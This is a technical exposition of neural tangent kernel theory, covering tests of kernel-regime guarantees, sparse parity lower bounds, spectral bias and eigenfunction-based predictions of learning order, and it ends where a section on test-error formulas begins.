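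### Guarantees borrowed from the kernel regime

Some methods use the kernel limit to justify a guarantee instead of a prediction. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested three of these methods in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*.

One concerns natural gradient descent, which rescales each step using an estimate of curvature and should converge quickly when a network is nearly linear. A theorem by Guodong Zhang and colleagues guarantees fast convergence under two conditions on the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of parameter gradients on the training inputs. Its rows must be linearly independent at initialisation, which makes the smallest kernel eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ positive. It must also change little around the starting weights:

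$$\|J_\theta-J_{\theta_0}\|\le\frac{C}{3}\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}\quad\text{whenever}\quad\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\frac{3\,\|r(0)\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}},\qquad C\le\tfrac12 .$$

The radius is three times the greatest distance that the linearised network's weights could have to move to fit its targets. Wenger and colleagues drew random weights at that distance and computed the $C$ that those weights would require. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 16 training points, a width of about 500 was enough for independent rows, but $C$ was still above $1/2$ at width $10^7$. Under the theory, the change in $J$ may shrink as slowly as $N^{-1/6}$, and at that rate the width must grow a millionfold to reduce $C$ tenfold. For a ten-layer WideResNet on 400 CIFAR-10 images, $C$ was many orders of magnitude too large, and more data made it worse.

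The width of $10^7$ therefore applies only to a very small problem, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition covers every point in a large ball around the starting weights, most of which training never reaches. When the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, but natural gradient descent may still be fast and the kernel may still stay nearly constant along the actual training path.

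The test on uncertainty used contextual bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. The NeuralUCB algorithm picks the action with the highest predicted reward plus $\gamma_t$ times the prediction's uncertainty, so a large $\gamma_t$ favours exploration. NTK theory gives a formula for $\gamma_t$ with a near-optimal guarantee. Wenger and colleagues tried it on six standard datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of width 100 or 1,024. The formula's $\gamma_t$ quickly became so large that the algorithm explored almost exclusively. This version ranked second to last, above only random choice, and often did no better than random. The wider network made no visible difference. A constant $\gamma_t$ of 0.01 did best, though one would not know that value in advance. Tuning the uncertainty during the run by marginal likelihood,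 a Bayesian measure of fit, did nearly as well.

All the NeuralUCB variants, including the successful ones, computed their uncertainties from the finite network's own NTK at its trained weights. So the kernel was useful for computation, and the failure came from a constant that theory derives for much wider networks. The theory also does not cover AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay used to train the networks.

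The remaining test measured forgetting, the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks after a network has trained on later ones. In the kernel regime, wider networks should forget less. Networks with one hidden layer forgot less as width grew on nine tasks of rotated handwritten digits, and their relative weight change approached zero. Ten-layer WideResNets trained on sequences of image classes also forgot less with width after five epochs per task, but mainly because the wider ones had learned each task less well. After 50 epochs per task, forgetting no longer fell with width.

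Wenger and colleagues attribute the last result to the relative change in the weights, which stayed large at every width. Weight decay may have caused part of that change. Their CIFAR-100 runs had 20 tasks of 2,500 images each and took about 20,000 steps in total. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001, weight decay would shrink the weights about sevenfold over a run at any width if the loss gradient did not oppose it. The result is good evidence about WideResNets trained in the usual way, but it does not isolate the effect of width.

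They tested architectures in current use and did not study µP or other infinite-width limits, and they accept that theory may describe wider networks well, possibly under a different parameterisation. They claim only that the kernel regime does not explain why the methods would work at practical sizes, not that the methods never work.

### Does adding a layer change the network and the kernel alike?

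In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the equivalence theorem of Arora and colleagues holds in practice. They compared kernel regression with ReLU networks of width 10,000, using targets drawn from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. Each of the 50 trials had 1,000 inputs in 15 dimensions, with two thirds used for training.

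| Predictor | Root-mean-square test error, one hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK with biases (the version that generated the data) | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NTK without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| NNGP kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times those of the matching kernels. The second layer lowered the network's error by 7 per cent, left the error of the NTK with biases unchanged and slightly raised the error of the NTK without biases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

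The experiment uses ReLU activations, equal hidden widths and a small learning rate, as the theorem requires. The theorem also requires a small output multiplier to suppress the initial function, and training to convergence. Liu and colleagues do not mention such a multiplier or report the final training loss.

A missing multiplier cannot explain the whole gap. The NTK equals the NNGP kernel plus another valid kernel, so the leftover initial function can at most double the kernel regression's expected squared error. For a fully trained, infinitely wide network, the root-mean-square error would rise by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$, to about 0.09.

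Incomplete training is a more likely cause. By a rough estimate from the kernel's formula, most eigenvalues of the training matrix are about 0.1 or below. After 3,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.002, a component with eigenvalue 0.1 would keep about 30 per cent of its initial error even with single-example batches, and 96 per cent with batches of 32. Training time also confounds the comparison of depths, because the two-layer network trained for 6,000 epochs and the one-layer network for 3,000. A second layer could not help the kernel, because the one-layer kernel had generated the data.

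Liu and colleagues also argue that the NNGP kernel should not be able to match the NTK because it describes an untrained network, but regression with the NNGP kernel does use the training targets. Similar errors from two kernels on a smooth target are not evidence against the theorem. The experiment does show that a width of 10,000, a small learning rate and thousands of epochs do not guarantee agreement, so one should also check the training loss.

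### Targets on which a fixed kernel needs far more data

A fixed kernel fails on some targets, and no increase in width or training time can fix this. Suppose each input consists of $d$ random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is the product of $k$ of them. The task, called sparse parity, is to find which $k$ signs are in the product. There are $\binom dk$ possible targets, which are mutually orthogonal functions of the input, each with a mean square of one.

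With $n$ training examples, every prediction of kernel regression is a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $k(x,x_i)$. These span at most $n$ dimensions, and the span is the same whichever signs matter. A space of $n$ dimensions can contain only a small part of each of $\binom dk$ orthogonal functions. Averaged over all the possible targets, the mean squared error is therefore at least

$$1-\frac{n}{\binom dk}.$$

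For $d=100$ and $k=3$ there are 161,700 possible targets. With 10,000 examples, any kernel fixed before the targets are known has an average error of at least 0.94, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. This includes the initial NTK of a network of any width. Yet exhaustive search almost always identifies the right three signs from 30 examples without noise, since each wrong choice matches all 30 labels with probability $2^{-30}$. A network that learns features can do better than the kernels by increasing its first-layer weights on the relevant inputs, although gradient descent needs many more than 30 examples to find those inputs.

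Real inputs are rarely this difficult for kernels. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) analyses a model it calls highly stylised, in which the target depends on a low-dimensional projection of the input. If the inputs vary much more along the relevant directions than along the others, kernels need far fewer examples than if the inputs varied equally in all directions. In the paper's experiments, kernel methods lost accuracy rapidly as noise was added to the inputs, while the trained network lost less. Kernels may therefore do well on clean images but badly on noisy versions of them.

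Compositional structure can produce a similar gap without a high-dimensional input. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) studies functions on a circle. Its main example uses a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back, which takes two ReLU neurons. Applying this function $L$ times in succession gives a sawtooth with $2^{L-1}$ peaks, so ten layers of two neurons produce 512 peaks. The NTK's eigenvalue for a wave with $k$ oscillations around the circle shrinks as $1/k^2$, and making the kernel deeper changes only the constant factor. The sawtooth is therefore very hard for the kernel to learn, even though a deep network can represent it with few neurons.

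Ganguli and Constantinescu state that NTK regression needs on the order of $4^L$ samples for the sawtooth, while the best possible estimator for networks of that size needs only polynomially many in $L$. The base of 4 seems to depend on how the ridge shrinks with the number of samples. If one can make the ridge as small as necessary, counting the frequencies to be fitted gives growth closer to $2^L$, which is still exponential.

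The comparison is with the best possible estimator, not a trained network, and gradient descent is known to fail on the sawtooth even for moderate $L$. Ganguli and Constantinescu tested trained networks on sparse parity, where an ordinary two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude below the NTK's. On smooth targets without high frequencies, the NTK did as well as the network or better.

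### What to expect in each setting

Unless the table states otherwise, gaps are in percentage points of CIFAR-10 test accuracy.

| Setting | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 2,048, squared loss, small learning rate, one network | Kernel 10 to 12 points higher | Lee and colleagues |
| The same, average of 64 networks | Equal to within half a point | Lee and colleagues |
| Fully connected, with augmentation, weight decay, large learning rate and early stopping | Network 5 to 8 points higher | Lee and colleagues |
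| Convolutional without pooling, 512 channels, base case | Kernel 6 to 10 points higher | Lee and colleagues |
| The same, with weight decay and early stopping | Network 0 to 9 points higher, depending on the parameterisation | Lee and colleagues |
| Convolutional with pooling, 1,024 channels, 4 to 21 layers | Network 5 to 7 points higher | Arora and colleagues |
| Bandit exploration set by NTK theory, width 100 or 1,024 | Little better than random choice | Wenger and colleagues |
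| WideResNets on a sequence of tasks, 50 epochs each | Forgetting does not fall with width | Wenger and colleagues |
| Width 10,000, targets drawn from an NTK | Network's error three times the kernel's, possibly from incomplete training | Liu and colleagues |
| Smooth targets on a circle | Kernel as good or better | Ganguli and Constantinescu |
| Sparse parity | Network's error lower by a factor of $10^4$ to $10^6$ | Ganguli and Constantinescu |

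## Reading which functions are learned first from the kernel's eigenfunctions

A fixed kernel learns different functions at very different speeds. For example, it learns a smooth target quickly and a sawtooth extremely slowly. It learns each of its eigenfunctions independently of the others, at a speed given by the corresponding eigenvalue. If a network's kernel stays fixed, its eigenfunctions and eigenvalues therefore predict the order in which the network learns the parts of its target. Observing that order is only weak evidence that the kernel stayed fixed, because networks with changing kernels often learn in almost the same order.

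### Eigenfunctions and eigenvectors

Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the inputs come. An eigenfunction $\varphi$ of the kernel $K$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, satisfies

$$\int K(x,x')\,\varphi(x')\,d\mu(x')=\lambda\,\varphi(x).$$

Averaging an eigenfunction $\varphi$ over the inputs $x'$, with each weighted by its similarity $K(x,x')$ to $x$, gives $\lambda\varphi(x)$. The eigenfunctions $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ can be chosen orthogonal with a mean square of one, and then $K(x,x')=\sum_k\lambda_k\varphi_k(x)\varphi_k(x')$. They depend on the input distribution $\mu$ as well as on $K$, so the same network has different eigenfunctions on different data.

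In practice one has $n$ training inputs $X$ and the matrix $K(X,X)$, whose eigenvectors $u_k$ are lists of $n$ numbers with eigenvalues $\ell_k$. For large $n$, $\ell_k/n$ approximates $\lambda_k$, and the entries of $\sqrt n\,u_k$ approximate the values of $\varphi_k$ at the training inputs. The approximation is good for the leading eigenvalues and poor for the smallest ones. If several eigenfunctions share an eigenvalue, the sample determines which mixtures of them appear as eigenvectors, so only the space they span is meaningful. An eigenvector has no value at a new input $x$, but one can extend it with

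$$\hat\varphi_k(x)=\frac{\sqrt n}{\ell_k}\,K(x,X)\,u_k .$$

### Each component decays at its own rate

Suppose first that data are unlimited, so that gradient flow follows the average loss over $\mu$. With a fixed kernel, the error $r(x,t)$ changes at the rate $-\int K(x,x')\,r(x',t)\,d\mu(x')$. Write the error as $\sum_k a_k(t)\,\varphi_k(x)$. The integral multiplies each term by its eigenvalue, and because the eigenfunctions are orthogonal, the terms do not mix:

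$$\frac{da_k}{dt}=-\lambda_k a_k,\qquad a_k(t)=e^{-\lambda_k t}\,a_k(0).$$

At $t=5$, a component with eigenvalue 1 has 0.7 per cent of its initial error left, and a component with eigenvalue 0.01 has 95 per cent. The first reaches 1 per cent at $t=4.6$ and the second at $t=460$. On a finite training set, the same formula holds exactly for the training residuals, with $u_k$ in place of $\varphi_k$ and $\ell_k/n$ in place of $\lambda_k$. The error at new inputs may not reach zero even when the training residuals do, and how much remains depends on the number of training examples.

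After $s$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the error along the $k$-th eigenfunction has been multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda_k)^s$. The largest eigenvalue limits $\eta$, so learning this component takes on the order of $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_k$ steps, as Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) point out in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. The number of steps depends only on the spread of the eigenvalues, because a larger learning rate can compensate for a uniformly small kernel.

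A component's eigenvalue sets the relative speed at which its error shrinks, but how much it lowers the loss also depends on how large that error is. A component with eigenvalue 0.01 and initial error 20 lowers the squared error four times as fast at the start as one with eigenvalue 1 and initial error 1. A loss curve alone therefore can't show which component the network is learning.

### Waves on a circle

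For inputs spread uniformly around a circle, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the angle $\theta$ between two inputs. Averaging a wave $\cos k\theta'$ with weights that depend only on the distance from $\theta$ gives the same wave at $\theta$, only smaller. The eigenfunctions are therefore sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel,

$$\lambda_k=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi K(\theta)\cos(k\theta)\,d\theta .$$

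The ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has $K(\theta)=2\cos\theta\,(1-\theta/\pi)+\sin\theta/\pi$. Integration gives $\lambda_0=6/\pi^2$, $\lambda_1=1/2$ and, for even $k$,

$$\lambda_k=\frac{2}{\pi^2}\,\frac{k^2+3}{(k^2-1)^2}\approx\frac{2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

For odd $k \geq 3$, the eigenvalue is exactly zero, and the network cannot learn these frequencies however wide it is or however long it trains. Because $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, the difference between the network's outputs at $x$ and $-x$ is linear in $x$, which is not true of a wave with three oscillations. If the hidden neurons have trainable biases that start at zero, the kernel gains a term $1-\theta/\pi$, which adds $2/(\pi^2k^2)$ to the eigenvalues at odd frequencies.

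| Frequency $k$ | Eigenvalue without biases | Eigenvalue with biases | Time to 1% error, with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 29 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.023 | 205 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 2,160 |
| 100 | 0.000020 | 0.000020 | 227,000 |

Under the $1/k^2$ law, frequency 10 should take 100 times as long to learn as frequency 1. With these constants it takes 330 times as long, because the lowest frequency has a larger eigenvalue than the law implies. Frequency 100 takes 105 times as long as frequency 10, so the law is accurate at high frequencies but only a rough guide at low ones.

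Training only the last layer makes the bias toward low frequencies much stronger. The kernel is then the NNGP kernel, whose eigenvalues at even $k$ are $4/(\pi^2(k^2-1)^2)$, and frequency 10 takes about 6,000 times as long to learn as frequency 1. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) finds the same fourth-power decay on an interval, where the eigenfunctions satisfy $\lambda u''''=u$ with boundary conditions at both ends. A rapid oscillation of angular frequency $\omega$ therefore has an eigenvalue of about $\omega^{-4}$.

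### Spheres and depth

On the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines. They are polynomials restricted to the sphere and sorted by degree $k$, starting with constants, then linear functions, then quadratic functions with their average removed. Rotating both inputs changes neither the kernel nor the uniform distribution, so a rotated eigenfunction is still an eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. Rotations map harmonics of degree $k$ to harmonics of degree $k$, and no smaller nonzero subspace of them is closed under rotation, so they all share one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$.

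In 2019, Alberto Bietti and Julien Mairal, in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, and Ronen Basri and colleagues independently derived that the two-layer ReLU network's kernel eigenvalues fall as $k^{-d}$ at frequency $k$ in $d$ dimensions. Bietti and Mairal trace this decay to the gradients of the first layer's weights, which contribute the factor $1-\theta/\pi$. As a function on the whole sphere, this factor has a sharp point at $\theta=0$, which only high frequencies can reproduce. In three dimensions, the network learns frequency 10 about 1,000 times more slowly than frequency 1.

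*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks reduces the error faster in directions with larger eigenvalues. The paper uses $d$ for the dimension of the sphere itself, so its exponent differs by one from the $k^{-d}$ given here. Each eigenvalue repeats once for every harmonic of its degree, and the number of harmonics of degree $k$ grows as $k^{d-2}$, so the $i$-th largest eigenvalue falls more slowly, as $i^{-d/(d-1)}$.

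Depth barely changes the decay. From the recursion for the NTK, the kernel of a bias-free ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers is approximately

$$(L+1)-\frac{L(L+1)}{2\pi}\,\theta$$

at small angles. Relative to the kernel's value at $\theta=0$, the point becomes $L$ times as steep, so high frequencies gain by a factor of roughly $L$, but the exponent stays the same. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that the eigenvalues of ReLU networks with biases fall no faster than $k^{-d}$ at any depth, and finds $k^{-d}$ numerically. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) shows that deep ReLU kernels can represent the same functions as the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance. Bietti and Francis Bach likewise concluded in 2021 that deep and shallow ReLU kernels have essentially the same decay. All these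 results concern the fixed kernel, so they do not limit what depth can do for a network that learns features.

Smoother activations make high frequencies harder to learn. *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) reports that replacing the ReLU with its square changes the eigenvalue decay from $k^{-d}$ to $k^{-d-2}$. The constants also grow exponentially with depth for such activations, so the asymptotic law may be of little use for a deep network.

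### Non-uniform data and the principal directions

Real inputs are not uniformly distributed, which changes the eigenfunctions. Basri and colleagues showed in 2020 that, on a circle with data density $p$, learning a wave of high frequency $k$ near the point $x$ takes time proportional to $k^2/p(x)$, so a region with a tenth of the data density takes ten times as long to learn at the same frequency. When the density is not uniform, sines and cosines are no longer eigenfunctions. A similar caveat applies in *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026), where the link between kernels and Fourier filters requires kernels that depend only on the difference between inputs.

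For high-dimensional data, the variances along the principal directions matter most. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give an approximate formula for kernels that rotation leaves unchanged, which include the NTKs of fully connected networks. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the data along principal direction $i$. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data, with degree $\alpha_i$ along direction $i$. Their eigenvalues are

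$$\lambda_\alpha\approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $|\alpha|$ is the total degree and $c_{|\alpha|}$ comes from the kernel's Taylor series. Suppose that two directions have variances 0.1 and 0.01 and that $c_1=c_2$. A quadratic function of the stronger direction then has the eigenvalue $0.1^2=0.01$, the same as a linear function of the weaker one, and the kernel learns the two equally fast.

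Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limits and find that it is accurate on several image datasets. It fails when the coefficients $c$ fall too slowly. For the ReLU NTK, it is also less accurate when a few directions account for most of the variance. Its accuracy declines as the data become less Gaussian, from CIFAR images to house numbers, handwritten digits and tabular data.

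Combette and colleagues argue more generally that spectral bias favours the principal modes of the dataset and that low frequencies come first only when those modes are smooth. In their example, a layer of random sine waves encodes a one-dimensional input before it reaches the network. If the waves' frequencies have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, the eigenvalue at frequency $\omega$ is proportional to

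$$e^{-(\omega-m)^2/2\sigma_f^2}+e^{-(\omega+m)^2/2\sigma_f^2}.$$

With $m=10$ and $\sigma_f=5$, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is 3.7 times the eigenvalue at frequency zero, so the kernel learns the frequency-10 component first. This is a convincing counterexample to a universal low-frequency bias. The general result applies only to infinite width followed by infinite depth, with a particular initialisation and a frozen kernel, and it excludes the ReLU. The numerical tests compare kernel spectra and do not track the order in which trained networks learn different frequencies.

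Clusters can have the same effect. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks on data in which most examples share a misleading attribute, such as waterbirds photographed in front of water. If two clusters contain 95 and 5 per cent of the data, with orthogonal means of length one and a variance of 0.1 in every direction, the eigenvalues for the two mean directions are $0.1+0.95=1.05$ and $0.1+0.05=0.15$. The network therefore learns the majority's direction seven times as fast as the minority's. That direction may be useless outside the training set, so a component the network learns early does not necessarily generalise.

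The order in which functions are learned also depends on the architecture. For ReLU convolutional networks, Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022) find in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* that the eigenfunctions are products of spherical harmonics over the channels of different pixels. The order depends on how the frequencies are distributed across the image, so it may differ from the order for a fully connected network.

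### Predicting the order on a real dataset

Since the eigenfunctions of a real dataset rarely have a formula, one usually works with the kernel matrix:

1. Compute the initial NTK from the network's own starting weights on $n$ training inputs, and find its eigenvectors $u_k$ and eigenvalues $\ell_k$. A few thousand inputs and one output are usually manageable.
2. Project the initial residual, including the random initial output: $a_k(0)=u_k\cdot(f_0(X)-y)$.
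3. Group neighbouring eigenvectors into bands before training, so that near-equal eigenvalues do not create a spurious order. For each band, add up the squares of the $a_k$.
4. For average squared loss, predict $a_k(s)=(1-\eta\,\ell_k/n)^s\,a_k(0)$ after $s$ steps.
5. Train the real network on the same inputs, save its outputs at logarithmically spaced steps, and project the residuals on the same initial eigenvectors.
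6. Compare the predicted and measured times at which each band falls to, say, 10 per cent of its initial size.

With $n=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.1$, the error in a component with $\ell_k=500$ should fall to 10 per cent of its initial value after 45 steps, and the error in one with $\ell_k=5$ after about 4,600. If the run stops at 1,000 steps, the second prediction remains untested. Bands that start with almost no error should also be left out, because a small error from another source can be large relative to the initial error and make the prediction look badly wrong.

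Ranking the bands correctly is a weak test if a simpler rule ranks them just as well, so the comparison is worth repeating with the plain kernel $x\cdot x'$ or with the principal directions of the inputs. The NTK's distinctive prediction is when each band is learned, including the overall speed. Extending the leading eigenvectors to held-out inputs with $\hat\varphi_k$ and fitting their coefficients to the network's outputs there checks whether the same components appear in the function away from the training set.

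This procedure is for squared loss. Under cross-entropy, one solves the fixed-kernel equation numerically and projects the solution onto the same eigenvectors instead of using the formula in step 4.

### What finite networks do

In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained a deep ReLU network on a sum of sine waves and tracked how well it fitted each frequency. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had larger amplitudes. Making the high frequencies larger was an important control because natural targets often have most of their variance at low frequencies, so almost any method would reduce the loss there first.

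The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that networks learn low frequencies before high ones with various architectures, loss functions and optimisers, including quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS, which use estimates of curvature. It contrasts this with conventional iterative solvers, which do not follow that order.

In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, Duraisamy (2026) trained a four-layer tanh network of width 128 on the sum of four sine waves of equal amplitude, with 1, 3, 7 and 15 oscillations on an interval. The network took 158 times as many iterations to learn the wave with 15 oscillations as the wave with 1. Duraisamy estimated each wave's eigenvalue by its Rayleigh quotient, $v^\top K v/\|v\|^2$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix and $v$ lists the wave's values at 256 grid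 points. The quotients fell as $k^{-2.01}$, where $k$ is the number of oscillations, which would predict an iteration ratio of about 225.

The ratio of 158 is good evidence for the order, but the exponent is weak evidence of how fast the eigenvalues fall. Sine waves are not the eigenfunctions on an interval with ends, so a quotient can mix contributions from several eigenfunctions. For example, the linear model $f(x)=wx$ has the kernel $x\,x'$, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, yet its quotient on $\sin(2\pi kx)$ over the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly $1/(2\pi^2k^2)$. Any smooth kernel whose values do not match at the two ends gives the same power of $k$, so the quotients would look much the same even if the true eigenvalues fell far faster.

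Evidence from networks that map one function to another is mixed. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) examines deep operator networks, in which one subnetwork supplies basis functions and another, the branch, supplies their coefficients. If spectral bias dominated, the branch should have larger errors on coefficients that oscillate faster across the inputs. On synthetic data with known frequencies, this tendency competed with the effect of the loss weighting modes differently. For data from differential equations, the paper treats its frequency estimates as only qualitative. In one problem, the error was spread evenly over all modes, which the paper suggests may be due to the data's low rank.

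### Uses in solving differential equations

Spectral bias does little harm when the solution is smooth. In steady-state problems such as $-\Delta u=f$, solving the equation suppresses high frequencies, and in diffusion they die out over time. Duraisamy counts medium-range weather forecasting as a favourable case, because the standard training data are already smoothed and the usual error measure gives most weight to large-scale patterns. Turbulence is unfavourable because it keeps regenerating small scales. If those scales span a factor of $10^4$ in frequency and the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-2}$, the slowest component takes $10^8$ times as long to learn as the fastest.

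The loss can alter this order. Some solvers, such as physics-informed neural networks, train a network on the residual of the equation. Suppose the domain is periodic and a linear differential operator multiplies a wave of frequency $k$ by $\sigma(k)$. Under a fixed kernel, the error in that wave then decays at the rate $|\sigma(k)|^2\lambda_k$. For a second derivative, $|\sigma(k)|^2$ grows as $k^4$, so if $\lambda_k\sim k^{-2}$, the rate grows as $k^2$ and the network learns high frequencies first. An analysis of such a solver should therefore use the kernel of the residual rather than the kernel of the network's output.

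The optimiser can change the order too. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) studies the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which uses curvature with a damping constant $\nu$. With a fixed kernel, the error component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays at rate $\lambda/(\lambda+\nu)$ instead of $\lambda$. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 and $\nu=0.01$, the rates are 0.99 and 0.5, and at $t=5$ the slow component has 8 per cent of its error left instead of 95. The undamped version, Gauss–Newton, gives every component above a numerical cutoff the same rate. In the paper's experiments, these methods sped up the learning of high frequencies. On handwritten digits, however, Levenberg–Marquardt ended with lower test accuracy than ordinary gradient methods, so removing the bias towards low frequencies can be harmful. Sinusoidal input encodings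 are another remedy for this bias, and *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists two more, losses that also penalise errors in derivatives and initialisations chosen by frequency.

*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses spectral bias to choose among solutions to a physics problem. Small networks of width 64 or 128 reconstruct correlation functions from a symmetry equation, the behaviour near one end and the value at one point. Infinitely many functions satisfy these conditions, but the trained networks came within a few per cent of the known answers. ReLU networks did worse than tanh or GELU networks, whose outputs are smoother. Polynomial fits that suppress high orders also worked when the strength of the suppression was right. The results support a preference for smooth functions,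 but not any particular account of how training produces it.

### Why the order does not identify a fixed kernel

Feature-learning networks learn functions in much the same order as a fixed kernel does. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks in the feature-learning regime, each on a single Hermite polynomial of Gaussian data or CIFAR-like images, and recorded how long each took to reach a mean squared error of 0.1. The kernel's eigenvalue $\lambda$ predicted this training time well, but the time scaled as $\lambda^{-1/2}$ rather than the $\lambda^{-1}$ implied by a fixed kernel. A function with eigenvalue 0.01 would therefore take 10 times as long to learn as one with eigenvalue 1, rather than 100 times.

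A linear network with one hidden neuron shows where the square root can come from. Let $f=awx$, where the input $x$ has mean zero and variance $\gamma$, and let the target be $y=x/\sqrt\gamma$, so that it always has variance one. The weights follow

$$\frac{da}{dt}=w\,(\sqrt\gamma-\gamma aw),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=a\,(\sqrt\gamma-\gamma aw).$$

When $a$ and $w$ start equal and very small, they grow exponentially at the rate $\sqrt\gamma$, so learning takes time proportional to $\gamma^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Freezing the kernel at $(a^2+w^2)\,x\,x'$ gives an eigenvalue proportional to $\gamma$, so learning takes time proportional to $\gamma^{-1}$. In both cases, the network learns directions with more variance first. The calculation covers only linear functions, so the evidence for the square-root scaling is experimental for higher-degree polynomials.

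If both regimes are about equally likely to produce a given order, observing that order is almost no evidence for either. A plot of learning time against eigenvalue on logarithmic axes is more informative. A slope near $-1/2$ counts against a fixed kernel, while a slope near $-1$ with the right overall speed is consistent with one. The held-out comparison with a linearised network is still necessary. The amplitudes must also be equal, or each component must be measured relative to its own initial size, because otherwise the slope may reflect only the target.

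### When the eigenfunctions themselves move

If the kernel changes, its eigenvectors generally change with it, and the components of the error no longer decay independently. Let $u_k(t)$ be the current eigenvectors and $a_k=u_k\cdot r$. On the training set, with the kernel matrix divided by $n$,

$$\frac{da_k}{dt}=-\lambda_k(t)\,a_k+\sum_{j\ne k}\Big(\frac{du_k}{dt}\cdot u_j\Big)a_j .$$

Jiang, Voronin and colleagues include only the first term, which describes how the error decays along the kernel's eigenvectors at a given instant. The sum accounts for the rotation of these eigenvectors, which transfers error from one component to another. Eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues rotate into each other fastest, because a small change in the kernel is enough to mix them.

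Suppose the initial kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 along $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the target is $y=(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$. If the kernel stays fixed, 67 per cent of the target remains unlearned at $t=5$, nearly all of it along $u_2$. Now suppose feature learning adds $10\,yy^\top$ to the kernel before the output starts to change. The eigenvalues become 10.5 and 0.48, and the leading eigenvector points almost exactly along $y$. At $t=5$, less than 1 per cent of the target remains unlearned. The network has learned $u_1$ and $u_2$ almost together, although their initial eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100.

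Recomputing the eigenvectors at every checkpoint shows how the kernel has changed, but makes learning curves hard to compare because the function each curve tracks changes between checkpoints. Projecting onto the initial eigenvectors throughout training keeps the functions fixed. The trained kernel's eigenvectors already reflect the targets, so they belong in a separate plot.

### Eigenfunctions and the features a network uses

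Lim and colleagues define a feature of a network as an eigenfunction of its NTK. This definition is convenient for studying learning speed, but "feature" usually means something the network computes internally and uses for its output, and a network need not compute or use the eigenfunctions of its initial NTK. On the circle, for example, $\cos 10\theta$ is an eigenfunction of the NTK of a ReLU network with random weights. No single neuron computes it, since each hidden neuron outputs the positive half of a wave that completes only one cycle around the circle. Training can produce $\cos 10\theta$ only by combining small changes in many neurons.

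Eigenfunctions depend on the input distribution, so they can change even when the network's weights, hidden activations and outputs stay the same. $\sin 10\theta$ and $\cos 10\theta$ share an eigenvalue, so we learn nothing about the network by singling out one of them.

Lim and colleagues split the kernel regression solution of a nonlinear two-layer convolutional network into one term per eigenvector and mapped the pixels to which each term was most sensitive. Terms with large eigenvalues responded to misleading attributes, such as a patch in the corner of a digit or the background behind a bird. This shows which parts of the image dominate the kernel's prediction, but not whether the trained network relies on the same parts. One can test this by removing the patch or replacing the background and measuring how the network's output changes.

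## Predicting test error from the kernel's spectrum

The eigenvalues of a fixed kernel determine how fast it learns each component of a target and how many examples it needs. A formula combines these eigenvalues with the target's coefficients to give the average test error at any training-set size. The formula is accurate for kernel regression on many real datasets, but a trained network can have a different error from kernel regression, and convolutional networks on images often do.

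### The formula

We write the target as $f_*=\sum_i v_i\varphi_i$, where $\varphi_i$ are the kernel's eigenfunctions with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and assume the labels have independent noise of variance $\tau^2$. Predicting the test error of kernel ridge regression on $n$ examples, with a ridge $\delta$ added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, takes three steps.

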